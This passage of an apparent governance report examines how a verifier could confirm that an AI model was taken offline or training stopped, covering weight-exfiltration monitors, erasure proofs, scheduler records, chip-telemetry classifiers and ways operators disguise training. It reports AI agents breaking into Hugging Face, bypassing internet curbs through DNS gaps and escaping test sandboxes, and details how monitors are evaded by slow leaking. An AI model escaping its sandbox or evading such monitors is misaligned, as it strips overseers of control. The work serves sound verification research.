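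This comparison covers only copies made from that one file while logging was on. Someone could also copy a backup, so the verifier needs logs from every location in the table. Security rules can make these logs more useful. Anthropic lists two-party authorization and control over the software on staff machines among the measures that protect its weights from non-state attackers. Requiring a second person's approval makes it harder for an employee to copy a model alone, but it does little against a company whose managers want a secret copy.

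Interviews can reveal copies that were never logged. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programs relatively simple to set up, but say their effectiveness depends on the accomplices, including how many there are. Interviews are therefore probably less effective at finding copies than at exposing a hidden training run, because one person with a drive can hide a copy, while hiding a whole training run takes a team.

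### Watching the way out

A verifier can't rule out copies that left before the order, but it can make it harder to take copies out afterwards. Because the weights are large, a limit on outbound bandwidth can make copying them off the site slow. At 10 Mbit/s, 1 TB takes more than nine days to transfer. Anthropic limits the rate of outbound traffic from its systems so that a large transfer stands out and security systems can block it. When it described these controls in May 2025, it expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult. But a site that still serves other models has to send replies to customers, so the limit must leave enough bandwidth for that traffic.

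Those replies could carry the weights of a forbidden model, a little at a time, in the choice of words. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose checking for this by replay. The operator's system logs each prompt and reply, along with the seed used to generate the software's random choices. A separate trusted server then reruns a random sample of the prompts with the same seeds and compares the tokens. Rounding differences between runs can change a token even when nobody has tampered with the reply, so the check has to allow for mismatches that rounding could plausibly cause.

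Rinberg and colleagues report that this left an attacker less than 0.5 percent of the channel's capacity on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model. For a 1 TB model and 1,000 GB of traffic a day, they estimate that leaking the weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They report the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another.

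Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a simple version of the alarm rule that goes off at the first token rated dangerous. This version missed their simpler attack every time and went off on nearly every stream of honest replies. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence over time, so the result is stronger evidence against that alarm rule than against replay itself.

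Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accumulate evidence across replies instead. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each reply by 1 + λ(*A* − *q*), where *A* is 1 if the reply contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, *q* is an upper estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and λ sets how strongly each reply changes the score. With *q* = 0.1 and λ = 5, the monitor multiplies the score by 5.5 after a suspicious reply and by 0.5 after any other. If 10 percent of an honest server's replies are suspicious, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. If a leak makes half of the replies suspicious, the score typically passes 200 after about 11 replies.

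The real monitor averages seven such scores and adjusts λ as it goes. It allows for errors in estimating *q*, which keeps its overall false alarm rate to at most 1 percent as long as traffic and equipment stay as they were during calibration. In tests on four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, it detected the simpler attack in all 1,000 simulated streams for each model, after a median of 6 to 14 replies, with no false alarms. An attacker who knew the seeds could do better by leaking slowly. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor never detected this attacker within 250 replies, even at the highest leak rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token.

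Replay works only if the trusted server is honest, nobody can alter the logs and the data has no other way out. A verifier who suspects the operator can't rely on any of these conditions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway for this situation that would hash everything entering or leaving a data center and send only the hashes to the verifier, who could later demand the matching data for a check in a secure facility. Passive optical splitters would let each side observe the other's equipment, so they wouldn't need a processor they both trust. If the operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one misreported record.

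Nobody has built the gateway yet, and replies would still be its largest leak. Cankaya and colleagues calculate a worst case of 40 Mbit/s for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, enough to leak 1 TB in under three days. They use the same per-token leakage estimate as the 200-day figure but assume far more traffic. At the invented site, which has a tenth as many accelerators, leaking 1 TB would take about 23 days. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) argues that statistical checks can limit such a channel but cannot eliminate it, and proposes replaying inference bit for bit.

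### Destroying the key

If the operator keeps its weights encrypted, it can make every encrypted copy unreadable at once by destroying the key. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the US standards agency NIST, includes this method, which engineers call cryptographic erase (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). According to NIST (2025), the new edition adds guidance on wiping keys and clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable.

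Key destruction is useful for backups and partner storage, where finding and overwriting every file would take a long time. It does not affect weights that are already decrypted, and running a model normally means decrypting its weights into accelerator memory. It also means that someone must prove a key is gone, rather than a terabyte of data. A typical key has 256 bits, which is short enough to write on a slip of paper. At the leak rate that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues failed to detect, the key could be leaked in about 8,500 tokens of replies, whereas the weights would take months. The method is much stronger if special hardware created the key and always kept it unreadable, but the verifier then has to trust the hardware.

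### Filling a device's memory

In a proof of secure erasure, the verifier sends a device as much fresh random data as its memory can hold and asks for evidence that all of it arrived. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that stores all of it has no room for anything else. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines success as the data filling all of the device's writable memory at some point in the exchange. In the simplest version, the device sends all the data back. In a 2010 protocol by Perito and Tsudik, it returns a short code computed from all the data. The key for that computation is the last part of the data to arrive, so the device can't start early and discard data as it goes.

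This fails if the device can get help, because an accelerator could pass the random data to another machine, keep the weights and let the other machine compute the answer. Most early protocols therefore assume that the device is isolated. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) makes the weaker assumption that outside help is slow to arrive, so the verifier can detect it by timing the answers.

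Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested seven protocols on three small microcontrollers and found them feasible, though slow devices took several seconds. The largest device had 440 KB of memory, while the accelerators in one of the invented site's servers have about 1.5 million times as much. Filling all the site's accelerator memory would take 1.6 million GB of random data, which would need about 15 days to send over one 10 Gbit/s link. Filling the servers' disks and ordinary memory would add to this. Some protocols avoid the transfer by having the device generate the data from a short seed, but one of these takes time proportional to the square of the memory size, and a faster one guarantees erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. None of the protocols is designed to prevent forensic recovery of old data.

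*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on a modern accelerator. The researchers stored 60 GB of random data in the memory of an H100 GPU and, at unpredictable times, requested a hash that required reading scattered parts of the data. The hash took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory instead. Running a 72-billion-parameter model on the same GPU pushed some of the data out and caused a visible delay. The researchers did not measure detection or false alarm rates, or set a formal threshold.

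On an 80 GB accelerator, this test leaves 20 GB free. A hidden copy of the invented model would then need seven servers instead of two, and the site would still have room for more than 350 copies. The verifier would have to fill nearly all of the accelerator memory to keep the model out, which would also stop permitted work.

### Destruction or sealed custody

To place a copy in sealed custody, the verifier watches the operator encrypt the weights, records the hash of the encrypted file and locks the disks in a room or container with seals that reveal tampering. The parties can split the key so that decrypting the file requires both of them, or any three of five trustees. Baker and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement for sensitive verification data, which would stay encrypted at a physically secure site.

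| Remedy | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying the key | Nobody can read the files that depend on it | Other copies of the key; decrypted weights |
| Proof of secure erasure | Random data filled one device's memory during the test | Disks outside the test; other devices; later reloading |
| Limits on outbound traffic | A bulk transfer over the monitored links would be slow or set off an alarm | Earlier copies; portable drives; small secrets such as keys |
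| Sealed custody | A known copy survives and the operator can't open it alone | Copies outside custody; theft of the sealed one |

Once the known copies of the weights are destroyed, nobody can steal them, which matters if the model is dangerous in anyone's hands. But the operator still has its training code and data, so it could train the model again. The invented site could repeat a run of 10^25 operations in about two weeks. Destruction also removes the evidence of what the model could do, and an operator that later wins an appeal can't recover the destroyed weights.

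A sealed copy avoids these losses. Investigators can study it under supervision and use it to test suspicious endpoints. But someone has to guard a valuable file for as long as the order lasts, possibly against a state. Scher and Thiergart say that work on protecting weights from theft has to start early.

For a temporary order, it is probably best to seal one or two copies and erase all the others on the manifest. This keeps the order reversible and leaves the guards only a few places to protect. The case for destroying every copy is stronger if the order is meant to be permanent and theft would be catastrophic.

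### Weights that are already public

A developer can't account for every copy of the weights once it has released them openly, as Meta did with Llama and Alibaba with Qwen. It can remove its download page and ask other sites to do the same, but it can't delete the files people have already saved, and it doesn't know who has passed them on. If 1,000 people hold a copy and each has an independent 99 percent chance of obeying a recall, the chance that all of them obey is about 1 in 23,000, and anyone who keeps a copy can make more.

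A regulator can still order known hosting companies to stop serving the model, and can test their endpoints. These steps can make the model harder to find and more expensive to run at scale, but they can't take it offline. The same is true of a closed model once someone steals its weights and posts them publicly.

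## Checking the developer's records that a run has stopped

A verifier can't find out whether an operator is still training its next model by counting copies of a finished one. But a training run keeps thousands of machines busy, and the software that manages them records much of what they do. A verifier who can read those records can check a reported halt in some detail, as long as the records haven't been falsified and cover every machine.

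### What a running job leaves behind

Suppose the invented operator was training a successor model of the same size on 16,000 of its 20,000 accelerators, while the other 4,000 served models that the order allows. The scheduler has an entry for the training job with its name, owner, start time and settings. It also records the job's allocation, which is the list of 2,000 servers reserved for it. The job uses 384,000 chip-hours a day.

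A training run's checkpoint writes are much easier to spot than its data reads. The training software saves a checkpoint every hour in case a machine fails. Each checkpoint includes the optimizer's working data as well as the weights, so it might take up 10 TB, and the run writes 240 TB a day. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a run of 10^25 operations on a trillion weights processes about 1.7 trillion tokens. At four bytes of text per token, the run reads less than 7 TB over its 18 days, or about 4 MB a second, which an ordinary disk can supply.

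The servers also pool their corrections to the weights after each batch. At two bytes per correction, a full set is 2 TB, and all 2,000 servers join the exchange at about the same moment. Serving also produces traffic, but a copy of the invented model needs only two servers, so its internal exchanges stay within small groups. A cloud company that rents out the machines can see some of this pattern. CoreWeave, for example, advertises a tool that uses signals from these joint exchanges to find the GPU slowing down a training job.

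If the operator rents its chips, it also gets a bill. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, this run costs $768,000 a day. But customers may pay for reserved capacity whether or not they use it, so the bill can stay the same after a real stop. Bills are probably more useful for finding rented clusters that the operator left off its list.

Reinforcement learning leaves an extra trace, because the machines that update the weights have to keep sending new ones to the machines that generate answers. At the invented site, sending a full set of weights means transferring 1 TB for each copy of the model. If the machines that generate answers keep running but never receive new weights, the operator is probably testing or using the model, which an order to stop training may allow. The verifier should look for small transfers as well as large ones, because the operator can send only the changes to the weights.

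### Matching the records against each other

| Record | After a genuine stop | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler entry | An end time, the account that ended the job, and no restart | The same work continues under another name |
| Accelerator allocation | Declared jobs or idle time account for all 2,000 servers | Someone has taken servers out of the scheduler's control |
| Checkpoint writes | One last checkpoint, then none | The run saves to other storage |
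| Data and checkpoint reads | No job opens the last checkpoint or resumes reading the training data | A job reads copies made earlier |
| Traffic between servers | The joint exchanges end on every server at once | A smaller run continues on another network |
| Cloud bill | Hourly charges fall, or reserved chips stay unused | Another account pays for the run |

The times in these records should agree. If the operator reports a stop at 2 pm, the scheduler should have ended the job then, the joint exchanges should have stopped within seconds, and the servers should have been free soon afterwards. If the exchanges continued until 5 pm, the reported time is wrong, though perhaps by mistake. A crash looks much like a deliberate stop at first, and training software may restart automatically from the last checkpoint. So the verifier should check that someone switched off automatic restarts, and check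 the records again a few days later.

The verifier then has to account for the chips that the job released. The closer the run was to finishing, the fewer unexplained chip-hours the verifier can tolerate. Suppose the next day's records account for 380,000 of the 384,000 chip-hours, leaving 4,000, or about 1 percent, unexplained. At 4,000 chip-hours a day, a new run of 10^25 operations would take years. But if the halted run was already 99 percent complete, finishing it would take only about 69,000 chip-hours, or 17 days at the same rate.

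A verifier cannot read all of a large company's logs. Lockwood, in his notes on OpenAI's infrastructure, puts its logs at more than 9 petabytes a day. Copying one day's worth over a 10 Gbit/s link would take 83 days. The verifier therefore has to search the logs where they are stored or request extracts. It should choose the machines and hours itself, after the operator has preserved the logs.

Comparing records from people with different interests also helps. A team that secretly continues a run might be able to edit the scheduler's history, but it is less likely to control the finance department's invoices or a cloud company's usage records. If management itself wants to cheat, a verifier would need records signed by the chips or readings from its own sensors.

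### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes several partial stops that followed. The company first paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited way to execute code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed workloads one by one.

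OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its "latest models intended for deployment". On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, and many workloads involving Astra, its upcoming model, were waiting to move to more secure systems. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. In its September post *Path to Astra*, the company dated the start of the large run to August 28. OpenAI later acknowledged that the pause "did not halt all research".

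The phrase "intended for deployment" leaves a large gap in the two-week pause. OpenAI attributed the July attack mainly to a research model that it kept for internal use. Taken literally, the phrase excludes reinforcement learning on a model like that from the pause, although the restrictions on code and tools may have stopped that training anyway. The pause didn't cover pre-training either.

Outsiders could check almost none of this. OpenAI gave the length of the reinforcement-learning pause but not its first or last day, the runs affected or the number of accelerators they had used. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security) and *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) both relied on the company's post, so neither is independent evidence of the pause. A rival could not have confirmed the pause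 by sending requests to ChatGPT. An inspector with the scheduler and storage records could have listed every reinforcement-learning job on the models concerned and checked whether any had updated a model's weights during the two weeks.

### The September pause

On September 20, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around its internet restrictions. It used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up network addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI's monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes after the relevant request, and a human reviewer acknowledged it about three minutes later. The run continued until someone stopped it by hand, about two and a half hours after the reviewer's acknowledgement. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses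 internet curbs* reports that staff had expected the run to stop automatically, and that when it didn't, there was confusion about whether it should have.

In August, OpenAI had said that its teams were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. If that rule applied here, the stop came about two hours late. In two and a half hours, the hypothetical operator's 16,000 accelerators would complete about 0.6 percent of their run. OpenAI wasn't trying to deceive anyone about this run, and its staff had every record they needed. Even management should confirm a stop from the records instead of assuming the software carried it out.

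OpenAI then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. A verifier would need clearer wording, because "with tool-use" might describe all three activities or only inference. If it describes all three, a pre-training run that used no tools could have continued. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that ChatGPT and the public API stayed available.

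The start date of the pause is also uncertain. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on September 20, the day of the incident. But OpenAI wrote that it had stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause the others, so those runs may have stopped later. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2. The scheduler's end time for each job would establish when each run stopped.

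OpenAI announced the wider pause on September 25 and the restart on October 23, 22 days after training had resumed. Anyone relying on those announcements could have believed for three weeks that the pause was still in force. Similarly, in July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused internal access to a long-running model only after it had restored limited access. Late notice may be reasonable for an internal safety measure, but it would not work for a pause that competitors were supposed to match.

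As part of its September decision, OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved in the incident, even after the pause ended. To check this, a verifier would register the hashes of that run's checkpoints and look for any later job that opened those checkpoints or copies of them. The operator would have to keep the relevant logs for as long as the promise lasts.

The developer should also keep its records out of its own agents' reach. During the pause, OpenAI set agents to attack its research systems, and they found ways to escape their isolated environments and move between systems. The company says it fixed the weaknesses, and The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that it now trains frontier models without internet access. Still, an agent that can move between systems might be able to alter the record of its own run. Sending each log entry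 immediately to separate storage, where research jobs can't change it, would reduce that risk.

### Anthropic's pause

On August 31, Anthropic announced a narrower measure in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, saying it had paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a simulated setting in which a model attempts tasks, together with the model's tools and the grader that scores the results. 北京商报 instead reports that Anthropic froze the configuration of some environments and paused non-essential training. The newspaper links this to a review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation records, in which Anthropic found three cases of its models escaping their test environments. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work.

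A verifier would struggle to see this kind of pause in most of the records described above. A run can use many environments, so the operator can remove the risky ones and continue with the rest. The scheduler would list the same job on the same servers, and the job would still write checkpoints every hour. Freezing an environment's configuration may not stop training there, because a model can keep training in an environment that nobody is allowed to edit. The verifier would need a list of the paused environments and a daily count of the model's attempts in each, which should fall to zero.

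"Higher-risk" and "non-essential" are also Anthropic's own categories. Without knowing what Anthropic put in them, a rival couldn't tell which activities would break the pause, even with an informant inside the company.

### Control Room

On November 9, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects every research inference workload, including the sampling of answers for training, and halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

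*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system in which a job's code requests a unique identifier from Control Room when a researcher starts the job. If the job involves a model acting as an agent, it also needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends its identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model on GPUs. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.

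To stop a job, a researcher or an automated monitor uses Control Room to terminate the job's identifier. Every engine then refuses requests from that job, whichever model they are for. OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers write and constantly change the code for their own jobs, while the company has only a few versions of its inference code. A faulty job therefore can't keep generating, even if its own code fails to act on an instruction to stop.

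The 35-second delay comes from a cache, which stores the results of recent checks so that the system doesn't have to repeat them for every request. An engine may therefore rely on a permission for a short time after Control Room has withdrawn it. OpenAI said that 35 seconds was the maximum and that "we are working to drive this number down to zero", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The delay hardly affects training progress, since the invented operator's 16,000 accelerators would complete about 0.002 percent of their run in that time. It could matter more if an agent is in the middle of an attack.

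The 35 seconds don't include the time before someone decides to stop the job, when a delay like September's can arise. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* notes that OpenAI did not explicitly connect Control Room with that failure.

If Control Room itself fails, the engines refuse every request until it is working again, so nobody can keep a job generating by disabling the service. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, reported that this already applied to frontier-model research in November and would extend to other research within days. Someone could still try to run an engine that works without Control Room's permission. OpenAI says it continuously searches for such engines, using ordinary software and AI agents.

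This gives management a central register of jobs and a way to stop one without relying on the team that runs it. Management can also test the system by terminating a harmless job and timing how long the engines keep answering. But CIOL points out that a refused job may keep running without new output. It could keep its accelerators, and a reinforcement-learning job might make a few more updates from answers it had already collected. Pre-training on stored text doesn't need a model to generate anything, so it may never need Control Room's permission. Management would probably still need the scheduler to halt that kind of run.

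Control Room so far gives outsiders little additional evidence that a run has stopped. OpenAI keeps the register, operates the engines and searches for unauthorized ones. CIOL found that OpenAI had published no independent test results and no figures for how many jobs it had stopped or how many of those stops were due to false alarms. A terminated identifier shows only that one registered job can't get more output, and the operator could register the same work again. The system doesn't cover ChatGPT or the public API, which OpenAI says it can already take offline by other means.

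An outside evaluator could learn more by choosing a job, watching OpenAI terminate it, and then checking the register against an inventory of accelerators. If registered engines and other declared work accounted for 2,490 of the invented site's 2,500 servers, the evaluator would ask to see the other ten, which are enough to run five copies of the invented model.

### Evaluators inside the company

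The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September could make these checks. He committed Anthropic to accepting them without waiting for competitors. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, wrote "Dario is right", which is an endorsement but not a promise of access. Even a firm promise to embed evaluators does not settle which systems they can search or what they may publish.

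The best example of such access at OpenAI is from before the pledge. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined how the agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. For the investigation, two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI over a total of six days. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR stated that the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it.

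There is less public evidence of what has happened since September. In October, METR and Redwood said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV. It is unclear whether they did this testing under the pledge, and finding security flaws does not confirm that training has stopped. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed the September pause from the scheduler's records.

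With the right access, evaluators should find it easier to confirm a halt than to investigate an attack, because they would not need to understand the agents' reasoning. They would need to search the scheduler, storage and network records themselves, interview staff and publish a sentence stating whether the run had stopped. The company could redact the technical details as long as it had no power to change or block that sentence.

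The evaluators would also have to stay for the whole pause or return without warning. If an operator secretly trained for four hours a day at unpredictable times, and any check during those hours would reveal the run, ten checks at random times would have an 84 percent chance of catching it, and 17 would have a 95 percent chance. One visit arranged in advance might catch nothing, because the operator could stop for the day. Good logs would let the evaluators review the days they missed, but the evaluators would again depend on the operator's own records.

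Evaluators also need a full list of the company's clusters and cloud accounts, and a way to check it against invoices and purchase records. Otherwise they could correctly confirm that a run had stopped on the cluster they were shown while it continued on rented chips.

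## Telling from chip readings whether training continues

If the operator's records may be incomplete or false, a verifier can check readings from the accelerator chips. Every chip reports its own power draw, temperature and memory use, and training loads a chip differently from serving. The readings can therefore suggest that a chip is training even when the scheduler lists its job as something else. They don't identify the model, so they are more useful for verifying an order to stop training than an order to take one model offline.

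### What a training step does to a chip

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the accelerators run a batch of examples through the model. This is much the same work as reading a user's prompt. The backward pass then goes through the model's layers in reverse. At each layer, the accelerators calculate a correction for that layer's weights and an error signal for the layer before it. Each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the layer's forward pass, so the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass. For the invented operator's model, which has a trillion weights, that means roughly 2 trillion operations per token in the forward pass and 4 trillion in the backward pass.

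The accelerators then pool their corrections and run the optimizer update. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed rather than arithmetic to limit this last phase, making the chip briefly quieter electrically. Serving has no backward pass or update.

A training run repeats this cycle for weeks, and every chip has to wait for the slowest one before the next step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models a large run as alternating between high-power calculation and lower-power communication about once a second. The invented run would be slower. If each batch has 4 million tokens, its 16,000 accelerators need about 1.25 seconds for the forward pass and 2.5 seconds for the backward pass. A monitor that reads each chip once a second would get about four readings per step in this run. It would get only about one per step in the paper's run, which is too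 few to trace the cycle. Real training software also overlaps some calculation with communication, which blurs the pattern.

When a chip is serving users, its power use depends instead on when requests arrive. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), a study of power use in data centers, recorded a GPU running a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The GPU's power jumped when a request arrived, stayed level while it generated answers, and dropped when a request finished. A busy server that handles many requests at once will show smoother power use than this, but nothing about serving should make its power rise and fall in a fixed rhythm.

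The verifier needs readings from inside the site to see any of this in detail. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that chips exchange corrections over a cluster's internal network, where outsiders can't observe them.

### Nine counters, read once a second

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026), Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari tested in detail whether ordinary chip readings are enough to detect training. They used nine counters that recent NVIDIA GPUs already provide: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the host computer. Reading these once a second does not measurably slow the GPU and reveals no weights or training data. A more intrusive system that they cite, which uses a profiling tool, adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running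 time.

The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200, using machines with up to eight GPUs. In 867 of the runs the GPUs trained a model, and 421 of these disguised the training. Another 352 runs used finished models, mostly language models. The remaining 185 covered other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, or left the GPU idle. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total.

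They cut each recording into 30-second windows, with a new window starting every 15 seconds, and calculated 166 features for each. These include the average power, how much it varies, how closely it resembles the power a few seconds earlier, and whether memory use is growing. A random forest, made up of 400 decision trees, then classified each window. Each tree classifies the window by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to its features, and the forest combines the trees' classifications. The tests are derived from labelled examples during training.

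Changes in the readings over time turned out to matter because a single reading can mislead. The researchers examined 286 ways of running a model without training it. In 101 of them (35 percent), the number of operations per byte moved from memory was within the range for training. Processing a long prompt can work the arithmetic units about as hard as training does.

The classifier correctly labeled 98.2 percent of windows from runs it had not learned from. It flagged 98.9 percent of the windows from training runs as training, along with 3.06 percent of the others. The runs included disguised ones, but the classifier could learn from other runs that used the same disguise. The result also depends on the mix of work, since 62 percent of the runs were training. At a site that has supposedly stopped training, nearly every window should come from other work, so false alarms will make up a much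 larger share of the flags.

When tested on each of nine GPU models after learning only from the other eight, the classifier got every window right for eight models and at least 99.4 percent right for the B200. A classifier that had learned from a single consumer GPU did much worse, often misclassifying more than half of the windows from data-center chips. A regulator would therefore need example recordings from several kinds of data-center hardware before an order arrives.

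### Five rounds of disguise

Rahman and Tajdari also acted as an operator trying to hide its training. In each of five rounds, they designed new disguises and then trained the classifier on them. The rounds produced 20 families of disguise. To estimate how well the classifier would handle a new kind of disguise, they withheld one family at a time and trained it on all the others. The ranges in the table cover the different families or versions in each round.

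| Round | Class of disguise | Detected by the previous round's classifier | Detected after learning from other disguises only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the GPU appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory; imitating other software | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble serving | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations of earlier methods | 83–100% | 98–100% |
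| 4, several GPUs | Spreading or staggering the work | 71–100% | about 100% |
| 5 | Disguises designed with access to the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

(The first classifier had no predecessor, so the figure for round 1 comes from one that had seen only undisguised work.)

Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it detected every instance of that disguise. Against unfamiliar disguises, it averaged 95.2 percent over the 18 families in the first four rounds and 92.2 percent over all 20. Gargiulo and Kulp later gave this average as 98.2 percent, but in the original paper that figure is the accuracy on the whole collection of runs.

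An operator can choose the most effective disguise, so the average detection rate over families is of little use in judging whether that operator would be caught. Detection was below 90 percent for five of the 20 families. The lowest rate, 42.6 percent, was for a disguise that combined inference with low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The researchers had designed that disguise using the previous classifier. Detection was 87.4 percent for a similar disguise for ordinary fine-tuning. The other three were training at low utilization (59.1 percent), automatic control of the GPU's load (80.4 percent) and training diluted with inference (87.3 percent). The 59.1 and 80.4 percent figures each come from a single version of the disguise, so another version could be easier or harder to detect.

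All five disguises use a single GPU. The classifier detected every multi-GPU family at least 99.6 percent of the time, because GPUs that train together have to exchange data in a recognizable way. These results are more encouraging for an order against large runs than for one that also bans fine-tuning, since the lightest fine-tuning was the hardest to detect.

Disguises also slow training. The four that Gargiulo and Kulp tested against an external current probe cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. At the invented site, an 18-day run would then take 25 to 58 days. An operator racing its competitors might not accept this delay, but one that only wants to fine-tune a finished model probably could.

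A regulator should keep its classifier secret, because access to it helped the attackers so much, but must also plan for a leak. Training on some of the round-five disguises helped the classifier with others, but the researchers leave open whether further rounds would make it robust or whether an attacker with a copy can always evade it.

### Learning only from known training

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier learned from examples of both training and other workloads. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gave its verifier only recordings of training. The verifier learned the pattern of GPU power use while Llama models train, then measured how far other recordings were from that pattern. Training runs with Qwen, a different family of language models, were close to it. Inference was further away, and so was the training of ResNet-50,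 an image-recognition model. BERT, an older and smaller language model, was near the boundary.

The experiment used one GPU in controlled conditions, so it is only early evidence that different language models leave similar enough traces for a verifier to recognize a model it has never seen. This would help when an operator is about to train a secret new model and nobody outside has recordings of it.

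But the method would have trouble detecting disguised training, because an operator can pass the test by making training differ from known training in any of many ways. The method seems better suited to checking a declaration of training, such as whether chips are really doing the one small language-model run that an agreement allows. Kimpson's check of a GPU's electric current, by contrast, makes disguise harder because hidden training has to look like a declared job.

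### Six hundred and twelve false flags

Suppose the invented operator has obeyed the order, and all 20,000 accelerators are doing permitted work. The verifier takes one 30-second window of readings from each. At a false alarm rate of 3.06 percent, the classifier flags 612 of them as training. Repeating this every 30 seconds produces about 1.76 million false flags a day.

Suppose the operator is secretly fine-tuning a model on two servers. The classifier flags about 16 accelerators correctly and about 611 wrongly, so only about one flag in 40 is correct. Counting the flags doesn't help much, because even if the errors were independent, the total would often vary by 25 from the 612 expected without the secret job, and the job adds only 15. A job on 200 accelerators would add more than 190, which the verifier would notice at once.

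Repeated readings reduce the problem. The verifier can raise an alarm only if at least three of five windows from the same accelerator have flags, which is the rule that Kimpson uses for his current monitor. With independent errors, the chance of this for a permitted accelerator is

10 × 0.0306³ × 0.9694² + 5 × 0.0306⁴ × 0.9694 + 0.0306⁵ ≈ 0.00027,

which is five or six accelerators at the whole site. Undisguised training would still set off the alarm almost every time.

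For well-disguised training, the same rule makes detection less likely. If the classifier flags windows of the hardest disguise 42.6 percent of the time, the chance of at least three flags in five windows is only 36 percent. It's better here to watch for longer and require a smaller share of windows to be flagged. Over an hour, the verifier has 120 windows per accelerator and might investigate any accelerator with 20 or more flags. The disguised job would average about 51 flags, and a permitted one fewer than four. If errors were independent, false alarms would occur less than once a year across the site.

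The verifier can also group accelerators that work together. All eight accelerators in a server usually belong to one job, so the verifier could ignore a server unless at least five of its accelerators are flagged in the same window. If errors are independent, this rule would produce about one false alarm every 290 rounds of readings, or ten a day.

All these improvements depend on the errors being independent, and they probably aren't. The classifier makes mistakes for reasons, and if a permitted job looks like training in one window, it will probably look like training in the next. In the extreme case, 3.06 percent of the site's accelerators run jobs that always look like training and the rest never do:

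| Rule | False alarms if errors are independent | False alarms if the same jobs always cause them |
|---|---|---|
| One flagged window | 612 accelerators | 612 accelerators |
| Three flags in five windows | 5 or 6 accelerators | 612 accelerators |
| Five of a server's eight accelerators | One server in about 290 rounds | 76 or 77 servers |

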